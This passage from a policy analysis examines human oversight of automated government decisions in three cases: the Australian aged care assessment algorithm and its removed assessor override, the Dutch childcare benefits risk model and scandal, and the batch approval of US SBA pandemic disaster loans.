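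Assessors could previously override both results. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence given to a Senate inquiry that, in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove this power. That was within about ten months of the Royal Commission's report. Emails released by the Department of Health and Aged Care (2026) show officials settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the change took effect. The department evidently knew by then that it would have to explain the change.

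An assessor who thinks the result is wrong has no legal power to change it. In a hypothetical case, a man with early dementia copes well during a morning interview but wanders at night. His daughter tells the assessor, who writes it down. If the scored questions don't capture the wandering, it won't affect the algorithm's result, and the assessor has to pass on a level of funding that she believes is too low. A difference of one level changes the funding by $5,300 to $20,000 a year.

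The department has a serious case for standardization. Without it, older people with similar needs could get different amounts of funding depending on who assesses them. That funding is also limited, and the department argues that standardization shares it out more consistently and fairly. An assessor has reason to be generous to the person they visit but doesn't meet the people who would wait longer as a result. Justice Powell made a similar point about welfare budgets in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

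But consistency helps only if the algorithm is reasonably accurate, and there is little public evidence that it is. The best way to build such a tool would be to follow people after assessment and see which services led to good outcomes. According to the Hindustan Times article, the designers instead relied on experts' estimates of how much support each set of answers called for. Errors in the questionnaires can also accumulate. If each of the 11 questionnaires gave the right answer 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. Many of the errors would be too small to change the funding level, so this is not an estimate of how often the tool gets it wrong, but it does suggest that a fair number of borderline cases could go either way.

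The department is very unlikely to have removed assessors' power to override the algorithm to save money on review. The assessor has already met the person, so the extra cost of an override is the time it takes to justify it. If that time cost $60, and a level set too low cost the person at least $5,300 a year, an override would be worth considering whenever the chance of such an error was above about 1%. The main risk is that assessors would also raise levels that were correct. Nobody knows how often they would, because the department removed the power without, as far as its publications show, measuring the quality of assessors' overrides against the algorithm's results. One way to find out would be to allow overrides with written reasons and count them.

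By mid-2026 some older people had challenged their results. Aged Care Guide gives what appear to be the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of the cases they decided. More than half of the requests were never decided, because applicants withdrew 215 and another 102 had no legal standing. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, so the 59% is no guide to the overall error rate, but it does indicate that human reviewers often disagree with contested results.

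### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

Complaints led Anderson to open an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight of the tool. Anderson's 104-page report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and made ten recommendations. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He added that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them.

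Anderson also criticized the lack of an adequate public explanation of how an assessor's entries produced a result, and called the tool a "technological black box". The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, nearly a year after the tool became mandatory and under three weeks before his report. He welcomed this, but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment. They need to be able to do so because a formula that combines 11 questionnaires is much harder to criticize on paper than Robodebt's averaging was.

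The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, he found that the government's public statements gave the impression that they concerned the current model. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. The last finding weakens both the department's position and the case for relying on assessors to correct the algorithm.

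Anderson found that the system was unexplained and had no adequate means of correction. He did not test whether the tool's clinical results were right or establish how many people had received a wrong one, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life reports that he said many of the outcomes were inappropriate, and the complaints support him in individual cases, but the overall error rate remains unknown. Even if it is low, the lack of an override would still be a serious problem for people who receive wrong results.

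### Partial routes back to a human decision

In July 2026 the department opened a first review route, which lets assessors refer complex cases to it when they believe the result is wrong. Anderson doubted that this was enough. It widens the review band a little, but the assessor who met the applicant still cannot decide the case and has to persuade someone who hasn't met them. Ministers also expect to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. They have commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and plan to publish it in the first half of 2027.

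Anderson recommended a simpler change, a law that would let the officials who make assessment decisions substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which in government replies usually means it has not agreed, and pointed to its escalation process. Mark Butler, the health minister, and Sam Rae, the aged care minister, acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right" and said the government would consider the report carefully.

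Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman in the Senate, had already introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let assessors vary a result when their clinical judgement showed that it was inaccurate, require notices to applicants to explain how the tool had been used, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment (HelloCare, 2026). Without the right to a reassessment, the override would not help people already on the wrong level.

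The bill depended on votes from outside the government. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties had signed an open letter calling for human oversight. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), a short item on a medical technology site, reports that in late November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. If that is accurate, assessors still had no override a year after losing it.

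The department that narrowed the role of human judgment here had never had to restore it after a failure. Its officials could read about Robodebt, and many people saw the parallel, including a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel. But a reader of the Royal Commission's report could have concluded that its lesson was about unlawful debts or income averaging, and that nothing in it stopped a department from standardizing care assessments under a new statute. Unlike Robodebt, which was unlawful, the aged care change was set out in law that ruled out a human decision.

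### Disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled Australians' support, is moving towards a similar system. After an assessor establishes what support a person needs, a computer-guided planning tool would generate their budget. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that many people fear "robo-planning". Supporters argue, much as they do for the aged care tool, that a computer should be more consistent and efficient than planners whose judgement varies, and therefore fairer.

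A computer will multiply hours of support by a price better than a person will, but deciding how many hours someone reasonably needs takes judgement. Disabled people's circumstances vary widely, and a standard tool is likely to do worst on unusual combinations of needs. The safeguard for people with such needs would be a planner who can depart from the computed budget and has time to hear why it doesn't fit. A planner who can only correct data entry errors would be in the same position as the aged care assessors.

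The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions, updated in 2025, warns that Australian courts have not settled whether an official must personally exercise every discretion. It advises agencies not to automate discretions until they have taken independent legal advice. Parliament can remove the legal doubt by authorising automated decisions in legislation, but this does not make them more accurate.

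### The missing general rules

Social security law allows a department's secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. It does not settle when a person must be involved or who checks. The Attorney-General's Department has consulted on the general framework for automated decisions that the Royal Commission recommended but has not finished it. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, put forward a bill on the same subject in September 2026.

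In his aged care report, Anderson found that the health department had complied with neither of the commission's recommendations on automation. The criticism seems fair for publishing the algorithm and explaining it in plain language, which the department could have done on its own. It is less fair for the proposed audit body, which a single department could not have created for the whole government.

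Agencies' disclosure of automation has been patchy, even though it requires no new institution. The Information Commissioner, who oversees access to government information, found that only 4 of 23 agencies disclosed their use of it. People who don't know that a computer made a decision are unlikely to ask for the rules it used, and advocates cannot compare agencies that don't disclose this.

Services Australia has gone further than most. Its 2025–27 automation strategy requires staff to consider administrative law at set points in each project. It has also begun reviewing its older automated processes, which might have caught the 2018 cancellation step. The agency can change these internal policies, and they do not bind the health department or the disability scheme. Until Parliament passes general rules, each department will decide how much human judgement to keep, as the health department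 did in 2024.

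## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the return to manual handling

In the Australian cases, officials were left out of decisions or had no power to change the result. In the Netherlands, officials decided every case that the computer flagged, and thousands of families still ended up with ruinous debts. Between 2013 and 2019 the benefits agency used an algorithm to pick out applications for childcare and rent benefit that looked likely to contain mistakes, which its staff then reviewed. The staff did not know why the algorithm had picked a family, and they applied a rule under which a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a small fault, so more review of that kind would have hurt more people. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, and the agency has since re-examined the cases of nearly all of the roughly 69,600 parents who came forward.

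### Monthly advances and the all-or-nothing rule

The agency, Dienst Toeslagen, was part of the tax administration at the time. It pays four income-dependent benefits, for childcare, rent, health insurance and the cost of raising children. Each comes in twelve monthly advances based on what the household expects to earn and spend, and the agency settles the final amount after the year ends. According to its annual report, *Jaarrapportage 2025*, it paid out about €21.6 billion for 2025 to 6 million households.

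Paying first and checking later gets money to people in time for the rent or the nursery bill. But parents who get a pay rise or cut a day of nursery can end up owing money unless they report the change at once. Childcare benefit involves the largest sums, averaging about €7,100 per award in 2025, against about €1,400 for the health insurance benefit. It covers only part of the nursery bill, and parents pay the rest.

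In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, Alexandra van Huffelen described how the agency used to treat mistakes. She was then the state secretary responsible for benefits. Until October 2019, the agency could treat a whole claim as unjustified if an official found that some information was missing or that the parents had not paid a small part of their own share. It then stopped the benefit, reclaimed it or did both.

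Suppose a nursery charges a family €15,000 a year. The benefit covers €12,000 and the parents owe €3,000, but they pay only €2,800. The nursery has received 98.7% of its fee, so a proportionate correction would take back about €160. Under the strict rule, the family had to repay all €12,000, 75 times as much.

The agency sometimes labelled people as showing "intent or gross negligence" only because their debt exceeded a certain amount. People with this label could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford, so forced collection could push them below the subsistence level. In some cases the tax administration also refused to join a voluntary settlement of their debts. The invented family, €200 short on its nursery bill, could end up in this position without anyone having shown that it meant to cheat.

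The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, upheld the agency's strict reading of the law for years and dropped it only in October 2019.

### The fraud affair of 2013 and the risk model

In 2013 Dutch journalists reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, claimed benefits in their names and kept the advances. The affair showed that paying benefits before checking claims left the system open to fraud. That year the government listed a new risk model among its measures against organized benefit fraud, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the agency's study of the model's consequences, completed in late 2024.

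The affair does not fully explain the model, which the agency began using in April 2013, soon after the news broke. Van Huffelen set out the model's history in another letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The model was meant to catch mistakes early, before they grew into large debts. This was a sensible aim, since a parent overpaid for one month owes far less than one overpaid for twelve. But a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the agency had confused the risk of a mistaken application with the risk of a fraudulent one.

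Each month, the agency's system drafted a decision for every pending application. The model scored each draft from 0 to 1, with a score near 1 meaning a mistake was likely. It used factors such as income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of childcare, and the distance between home and nursery. A small parental contribution often raised the score. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

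Each month the agency sent its staff as many of the highest-scoring applications as they could handle, so the cut-off score varied with staffing. It left out applications in which nothing had changed, those already under objection and those that staff had checked recently. Between April 2013 and November 2019 it selected almost 93,000 applications, or roughly 1,160 a month. About 67,000 were for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit.

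Staff had trained the model on thousands of applications that colleagues had marked as correct or incorrect, and later added cases that the model had selected and others picked at random. Random selection helps, but most of the examples came from reviewers applying the strict rule. If those reviewers had marked an application as incorrect because the parent never answered a letter, the model could have learned to flag people who don't answer letters.

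Staff also reviewed every application or change made by people on the agency's supervision list, often for years. The list included about half the benefit recipients in the agency's register of suspected fraud, and van Huffelen could not say why it had chosen that half. The results of these reviews became training examples, so people whom officials had once suspected added to the evidence of what a risky applicant looked like.

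### Nationality in the risk score

One of the model's indicators raised the score of applicants without Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Van Huffelen said the agency included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes had trouble applying. The agency used those mistakes as grounds for selecting people for checks, when they were a reason to offer help with the form. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the agency's explanation, said that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

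In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the agency's use of nationality in the model was illegal. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the authority found the processing unnecessary, because the agency had less intrusive options, and also discriminatory and therefore improper. The authority fined the tax administration in December 2021.

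The agency had by then dropped the nationality indicator because it no longer predicted mistakes well, removing it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. Agency staff later looked at the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019 and found that people without Dutch nationality were still over-represented, as were single parents, households with incomes under €20,000, city dwellers and families using many hours of childcare. This is partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but van Huffelen accepted that she could not rule out bias. A further analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, which combined age and citizen service number, had also had a discriminatory effect.

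### What the reviewers could see and do

Reviewers received applications without the risk score or the reason for selection. Hiding the score can be defended, because people tend to defer to a computer's output. But if reviewers had known, for example, that the distance between home and nursery had raised the score, they could have phoned the parent to ask about it. Instead they had to check the claim against all the legal conditions. They could request a few documents or full evidence covering a longer period, and each extra document was another that a parent could fail to send or the agency could lose. When documents did not arrive, or staff did not record them properly, the agency wrongly cut the benefit.

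Reviews also delayed payments. New applicants got nothing until the review ended, sometimes several months later. People already receiving a benefit kept getting the old amount during the review, without the increase they had asked for.

Without a review, the computer would normally have paid what the family had claimed, so review mainly protected the public against wrongful payments. Some reviews raised a benefit, but in 60% to 70% of cases the reviewer reduced or stopped it. In the invented example above, a review that uncovered a €200 shortfall created a €12,000 debt. The break-even rule from the first section assumes that a reviewer removes a loss, but under the all-or-nothing rule even a competent, conscientious reviewer could cause the family a loss, and hiring more reviewers would not have helped.

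### What the case files show

After several investigations of the model itself, the agency still knew little about what had happened to the people the model selected. Its 2024 study compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. Staff who had never handled the model's cases recorded what their colleagues had done, and two outside professors validated the design and results.

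For each benefit, the researchers chose 100 files from each of six groups, such as people whose benefit the agency had stopped, reduced sharply or left unchanged. The samples therefore covered every kind of outcome, but they do not show how common each one was. The rent benefit comparison failed because it used people whom staff had just checked, so the reviewers requested documents in only 12 of 600 files. The childcare comparison worked better, since it used parents whom the agency had selected only for their high benefit.

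| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high amount |
|---|---|---|
| Agency asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Parent did not reply, or not fully | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Agency then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff phoned the parent or someone else | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Parent objected or asked for a revision | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
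| Agency accepted the objection or request | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
| Agency marked future changes for manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The agency concluded that it had no evidence of treating parents selected by the model more harshly than others. That seems right, but it may have treated both groups harshly. By law, the agency had to ask for documents, then send a reminder, and could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. But among parents who had not fully replied, it sent a reminder to only about a third of those selected by the model and 7% of the other group. In some of its processes, it stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder, which was unlawful.

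In 92 of the 100 files where the agency had stopped a childcare benefit after the model's selection, it had asked for documents. It received no full reply in 88 of those cases and sent a reminder in six of the 88. A person had handled each case, but in most of them the reviewer did not have all the documents the agency had requested. Thirty of the 100 parents objected, and 21 of them succeeded. People who object tend to have stronger cases, but that rate still suggests that some of the other 70 had also lost money wrongly. Only about 4% of all the applications the model selected led to an objection.

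The study did not judge whether any individual selection or decision was right, because the rules and the information available had changed since. The later redress scheme gives a rough idea of how often decisions were wrong. About 5,500 of the 80,000 or more people selected by the model, or 7%, have since been recognized as victims of the scandal. In the childcare sample, excluding the group chosen because they were victims, the share was almost the same for people selected by the model (146 of 500) and by the high-amount checks (145 of 500).

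The agency could also review parents' claims without the model, when a special fraud team suspected the childcare organization they used. Even a perfectly fair model would therefore have left many of the scandal's victims in the same position. The model was still discriminatory, and it helped determine who faced the strict rule.

### Stopping the model and reassessing the parents

The agency stopped using the model in November 2019 because objections and complaints were piling up and it needed the reviewers to deal with them. In July 2020 managers permanently ended its use because it did not comply with European data protection law. The agency had not adequately described the privacy risks or its measures against them. It approved the required assessment in March 2021, eight months after abandoning the model.

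The reversal was unusual because staff at first checked fewer new claims, while a much larger human effort went into reconsidering old decisions. A new redress unit, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen, gave each parent a quick first test and then a full assessment of their file, with a personal case handler. Recognized victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more if they lost more.

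Parents could register until 1 January 2024. The unit finished the first tests by the end of 2024 and nearly all the full assessments by the end of 2025, more than six years after the strict rule ended. About 360 parents, or 0.5%, were still waiting, some because the unit could not reach them. Parents rated their case handlers well but found the process long. At the end of 2025 the unit still employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff, fewer than planned, and struggled to recruit senior lawyers.

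The end of the assessments did not end the operation.

| Redress work at the end of 2025 | Received or known | Decided or closed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections, all schemes | 19,903 | 11,200 | |
| Children of affected parents | 122,715 | 121,311 | 115,368 |
| Former partners | 8,434 | 7,091 | 5,261 |

About 8,700 objections remained open. The agency closed as many objections in 2025 as in all earlier years combined. At that pace, the rest would take about another year and a half, even if no new ones arrived. It has settled about 2,500 objections with a standard offer. Parents whose losses exceeded the basic compensation are still negotiating settlements. A separate scheme for people whom the agency wronged over the other three benefits issued its first decision only in November 2025.

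At €30,000 each, compensating the 5,500 recognized victims among the people the model selected would cost at least €165 million, far more than reminder letters would have cost. That total excludes any extra damages and the case handlers' salaries.

Debt collection has also resumed for many families. The government had paused it for about 100,000 people connected with the redress operation. By July 2026 it had lifted the pause for about 71,000 of them, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report to parliament. The state has cancelled debts that the scandal caused through 2020, but a parent who received too much benefit in 2022 still has to repay it.

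### Manual handling and enforcement today

In 2025 staff handled 250,000 calculations by hand, across all four benefits, because the automated system could not finish them by itself. That is less than half a percent of the about 55 million changes the agency processes each year. Without a comparable figure from before the scandal, it is unclear whether people now review a larger share of cases. Staff also checked tens of thousands of cases as part of the agency's supervision.

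Manual work is shrinking in one area. The agency now combines data from childcare organizations with parents' applications before it settles the final childcare award, and says this has significantly reduced manual handling compared with 2022 and 2023. The decline may well be good for parents. If the nursery has already reported the hours and hourly rate, the agency doesn't have to write to parents for them, and parents don't lose a benefit for failing to reply.

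The agency also lowers advances during the year when reliable data suggest a family is receiving too much. It did this for more than 50,000 people in 2025. In a 2024 trial using childcare data, the agency could isolate the effect for just over 100 people, and its changes matched their final figures. Anyone who receives a letter about their childcare data has three weeks to block the change. Someone who doesn't open the letter will get at least one reduced payment but can correct the figures afterwards, whereas Robodebt sent such people a bill.

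For now the agency makes these changes only when they lower a household's total, although under its own policy it should help people who claim too little as well as those who claim too much. It had also hoped to test a "cautious advance", which would let people choose to receive 80% of the estimated amount to reduce their risk of debt. In July 2026 the ministry shelved the test because of technical limits and other priorities.

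Risk selection has also returned, in a different form. In 2021 the agency tested a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications. The new system picked cases using fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and its developers chose not to reuse the old training examples. Reviewers knew why they had received a case and told the applicant the reason. A second pilot of a rent selection model was under way in late 2024, and by mid-2025 a selection tool for rent benefit was in regular use.

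Officials manually check some childcare benefit applications to see whether both parents work, as the benefit requires. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, they choose from cases that the government's data cannot settle, and having a partner abroad is not itself a factor. But the ministry acknowledges that the data settle the question less often when an application involves another country. Families with a partner abroad are therefore probably more likely to be checked. The effect could be small and the check may be justified, but after the experience with nationality, the agency should measure the effect.

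The agency now calls its handling of suspected abuse "intensive supervision". The process fully covered individual cases in 2025, and the agency planned to extend it to connected cases in 2026. Officials register a signal, check whether the person was entitled to the benefit, and investigate whether the person was to blame only if necessary. Deliberate abuse leads to penalties, and prosecutors take over in exceptional cases. The agency has also removed old markers that sent all of a person's future changes to staff, and tightened the rules for adding new ones. This is much better than inferring bad intentions from the size of a debt, but the process is too new to judge by its results.

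### Current rules on risk profiling

Dienst Toeslagen's *Visie op algoritmische systemen*, the agency's policy on algorithms, makes random samples the foundation of its supervision. Everyone then has the same chance of being checked, and the agency can learn how common mistakes are among people it would not otherwise suspect. Targeted checks need statistical evidence of a specific problem and should be temporary. They may use only rules written by people, not models that learn from past cases.

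The policy also requires a human official to decide before a risk selection has consequences for someone, unless a specific law allows full automation. That official must understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the decision. The reviewers of 2013 to 2019 would not have met this requirement, because they didn't know why they had been given a case. The policy accepts limited human supervision for services such as warning people that their income seems to have changed.

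Managers can depart from these requirements after weighing the risks and giving reasons. Some flexibility is hard to avoid in an agency this size, but it leaves the agency's own management to decide how far the policy binds it.

National rules fill part of the gap. Eddie van Marum, then the state secretary for digital affairs, explained them in Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie's *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren* (2025). The data protection authority considers that selecting someone for a check is not an automated decision under European law, provided that a person then makes a meaningful judgement, not just a nominal one, before anything significant happens to the person selected.

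If a risk selection leads to a check and then to a decision, the agency must say so in the decision. In March 2025, Parliament asked the government to make sure agencies always do this. Van Marum replied that many agencies would have to change their systems substantially and that some might never manage it fully, so he would begin with checks for fraud and other irregularities. Some agencies did not mention risk selection in their privacy statements.

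He also pointed to the EU's AI Act, which will require organizations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. He expected the requirement to apply to new systems from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026).

### How much of the change has lasted

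| Measure | 2013 to 2019 | 2025 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases a person reviews | About 1,160 applications a month, chosen by the model | Under 0.5% of changes handled by hand, with manual work falling in final childcare awards |
| Time and information | No reason for the selection, few reminders | Reviewers should know the reason and have better data from nurseries |
| Power to change the result | Reviewers decided, but under an all-or-nothing rule | Reviewers may depart from the norm where fairness requires it |
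| What the change rests on | Strict case law | The court's 2019 change of course, plus an internal policy |

The end of the all-or-nothing rule is the part of the change most likely to last. It does not depend on a staffing budget, and the agency could not easily bring the rule back without defying the courts. It also protects people whose cases no reviewer sees. The ban on models that learn from past cases is weaker because it is a policy that managers may set aside, but it will probably last for some years because people remember the scandal.

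The information and powers that reviewers now have are improvements on paper, and the agency has tried them in the rent pilot. It is harder to tell whether they still work under pressure. The test would be to sample stopped benefits, as the 2024 study did, and count how many of the parents who had not replied got a reminder.

The large increase in human review was always temporary. The redress unit is already winding down its assessment teams, and the agency is moving their staff to the remaining work where it can. This is expected when a backlog clears and does not mean that the agency has returned to its earlier practices. But families still receive advances based on estimates. In 2025, 6.5% of final awards left people owing more than €500, and the government does not expect to replace the system soon.

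## US disaster loans: approval in batches and its end in August 2020

In the spring of 2020 the US Small Business Administration (SBA) lent to businesses hurt by the pandemic with so little checking that a great deal of money probably went to fraudsters. Dutch reviewers made the opposite mistake, looking mainly for wrongful payments and often harming the families they checked. The SBA's software cleared applications in groups, and employees approved whole groups without opening the files. In August 2020 the agency stopped this and had its staff review every application. By then it had approved about four-fifths of the loans it would ever make under the program, and auditors later found that reviewers were still approving loans they should have refused.

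### Disaster lending before and during the pandemic

SBA has long lent directly to businesses after hurricanes and earthquakes through Economic Injury Disaster Loans. Before the pandemic it received about 65,000 disaster loan applications a year. It checked an applicant's income against tax records, and at least two employees had to approve each loan, a safeguard known as the Rule of Two.

In March 2020 the Small Business Administration (SBA) declared the whole country a disaster area. On March 31 it received more than 680,000 applications, more than it would normally receive in ten years. By the end of July it had received more than 14 million, according to the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response* (2020). It had approved 3.2 million loans worth $169.3 billion, compared with $66.7 billion for all earlier disasters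 since 1953. Congress also created grants of up to $10,000. Applicants could ask to be paid within three days and could keep the money even if SBA refused them a loan.

SBA relaxed its standards to keep up. In internal memos that March, it stopped requiring tax returns from businesses and began to treat an adequate credit score as proof that a borrower could repay. On 27 March, Congress prohibited the agency from obtaining tax records, so SBA had to accept applicants' own statements about when their business started and how much it earned. SBA officials have since described tax records as their main protection against fraud before the pandemic, according to *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The law did take that protection away, but SBA had already stopped requiring tax returns from most applicants.

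### How batch approval worked

SBA's application website crashed repeatedly in March, and the agency turned to a contractor, RER Solutions. One of RER's subcontractors, Rapid Financial Services, built a new system that compared each application with commercial databases of identities, phone numbers, bank accounts and credit histories. The system took less than a second to recommend that SBA approve the application, decline it or have someone review it.

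If the software raised a serious concern, a loan officer looked at the application and a team leader then made the final decision. Other applications went straight to a team leader. Rapid had expected SBA to examine applications one at a time, but the agency asked for a function to approve up to 500 at once and used batches of 25 to 50.

*Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022) is a staff report by the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis about the conduct of the previous, Republican administration. The director of SBA's processing center told the staff that team leaders could not open the individual files in a batch. Their review was therefore nominal, because they could approve the batch but not read the applications in it. The staff estimated that up to 1.6 million of the 3.9 million loan applications that SBA eventually approved may have had no review by an employee.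 That is 41% of approvals, but the 3.9 million includes loans from 2021 and 2022. The share is closer to half if measured against the 3.2 million loans that SBA had approved by the end of July 2020.

SBA let the software include applications with up to two signs of fraud that the agency considered minor, such as an email address that failed validation, a business registration the software could not confirm or an applicant located abroad. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the inspector general later found that SBA had blocked most of the millions of attempts from foreign internet addresses. But between March 2020 and November 2021 it still processed more than 233,000 and paid out 41,638 loans and advances.

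SBA said it had kept the Rule of Two because the software was the first reviewer and the team leader was the second. The inspector general, Hannibal Ware, rejected this because staff ignored some of the software's warnings and the software could verify only about 60% of bank accounts. Team leaders could not open the files, so no person reviewed a batched loan. SBA still followed the Rule of Two only for applications that the software sent to a loan officer.

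### What happened to flagged applications

Loan officers had a target of four decisions an hour, and team leaders had to make 10 to 12. SBA's guide told officers to approve an application even if the applicant had failed an online identity check, or if the owner's details did not match or belonged to someone listed as dead. By the time the agency told officers to ask for identification in these cases, it had approved more than 1.3 million applications. In the spring of 2020, moving applications from the batches to loan officers would have stopped little identity theft, because officers had instructions to approve applications despite these warning signs.

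SBA approved nearly all of the applications it handled in batches but fewer than half of those the software sent for manual review. Some of that gap must reflect weaker applications in the manual group, so it does not measure how good the reviewers were.

The cost of review was a poor reason to skip it. The SBA agreed to pay RER more than $40 for each application its software processed, while a 15-minute review would have cost $15 at an assumed $60 an hour. The average loan was about $53,000. Assuming that officers caught only half of the fraudulent applications and that fraudsters repaid nothing, review would have covered its cost if about one application in 1,800 was fraudulent.

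The better excuse for batch approval is that individual review would have taken too long. At 15 minutes each, the 1.6 million batched applications would have needed 400,000 hours, or ten weeks' work for 1,000 officers. SBA did not have 1,000 officers to spare in April, when its disaster office had about 3,700 employees and contractors and millions of businesses had lost their income. By the end of July the office had more than 9,100 employees and contractors, but it was still approving applications in batches.

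### The inspector general's findings and SBA's objections

Ware's office had warned SBA about the risks in April 2020. In July it told the agency that banks had reported more than 5,000 suspected frauds. Its October report listed much larger sums, which overlap and so cannot be added together:

- $62.7 billion in loans to applicants who shared an internet address, email address, bank account or business address with another borrower
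- $14.3 billion in loans for which the bank account had changed since the application
- $1.1 billion in loans and grants to businesses that had apparently registered for tax too late to qualify

In one case, SBA received 22 applications from a single internet address, supposedly for 22 farms in six states. Most listed different bank accounts, which helped them pass the software's checks. The applicants then switched to accounts at three other banks before SBA paid out $1.9 million.

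SBA rejected all the findings. Its administrator, Jovita Carranza, and its disaster chief, James Rivera, argued that Ware had mistaken ordinary business for fraud. They had investigated the ten internet addresses with the most loans and found law firms, accountants, a bank branch and the wifi of a religious or cultural center in Brooklyn. The most common business addresses belonged mainly to taxi and ride-hailing companies, whose drivers had given the head office as their own address. SBA itself had invited more than 2 million applicants to correct their details, including bank accounts. It also said its software had helped reject 5.1 million applications and that it had begun strengthening its checks before Ware's July warning.

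The objection about shared addresses has some merit, but the ten internet addresses accounted for only 1,541 of the 977,086 loans in that group, or 0.16%, and were the most likely to belong to an accountant with many clients. A fraudster with four fake businesses would be much further down the list. Ware had testified that he called the fraud "potential" because his office had not reviewed each loan. His figures therefore show how many loans needed closer review, not how many were fraudulent. The dispute continued for years. Ware's office estimated more than $200 billion of potential fraud in this program and the Paycheck Protection Program together, while SBA estimated about $36 billion.

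SBA also objected that a person reviewing one application at a time could hardly spot a pattern that an algorithm had missed. One of Ware's examples supports this. The software flagged 38 applications from one person as potentially fraudulent or duplicates, but different loan officers received some of them, and SBA paid at least two, for $384,600. But SBA found in August that the software did not always link related applications, so it could have marked some duplicates as clean. Reviewers needed software that showed them the connections and time to follow them up.

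By 2022, under a new administration, the agency's position had changed. The Spokesman-Review's *SBA approved loans with signs of fraud early in pandemic* (2022) quotes an SBA spokesperson saying that the Trump administration had "prioritized speed over certainty".

### Every application reviewed, from August 2020

On 10 August 2020, Ware's office briefed Carranza on the duplicate loans. The same day, SBA emailed its processing staff new instructions that curtailed batch approval and required loan officers to resolve every warning from the software and record how they resolved it. According to GAO, staff reviewed all applications before approval from then on. The change came more than three months after Ware's first warning.

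| Date | Change | Loans approved so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | SBA stops requiring tax returns from businesses, then Congress prohibits it from obtaining them | |
| April 2020 | Software starts processing applications, and SBA approves those without serious flags in batches | |
| August 2020 | Staff start reviewing every application | About 3.2 million |
| December 2020 | Congress lifts the ban on tax records | |
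| April 2021 | SBA starts checking tax records and the Treasury's Do Not Pay lists | |
| Mid-2021 | Full anti-fraud process in place | Over 3.8 million |
| May 2022 | Program ends | About 3.9 million |

The SBA took four months to start using tax records again after Congress allowed it to, because it had to change its software, sign an agreement with the IRS and get approval for a new application form. During those months it made 133,832 payments, worth about $8.5 billion, without checking tax records. In the month it resumed those checks, it also added the Do Not Pay service, which lets officials check applicants against federal lists of people who may be ineligible for payments, such as those who have died.

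GAO calculated that over $210 billion of an eventual $385 billion had gone out before the full process was in place. The delay looks worse by number of loans, because SBA had already approved 97% of them. Much of the remaining money probably went to increase existing loans.

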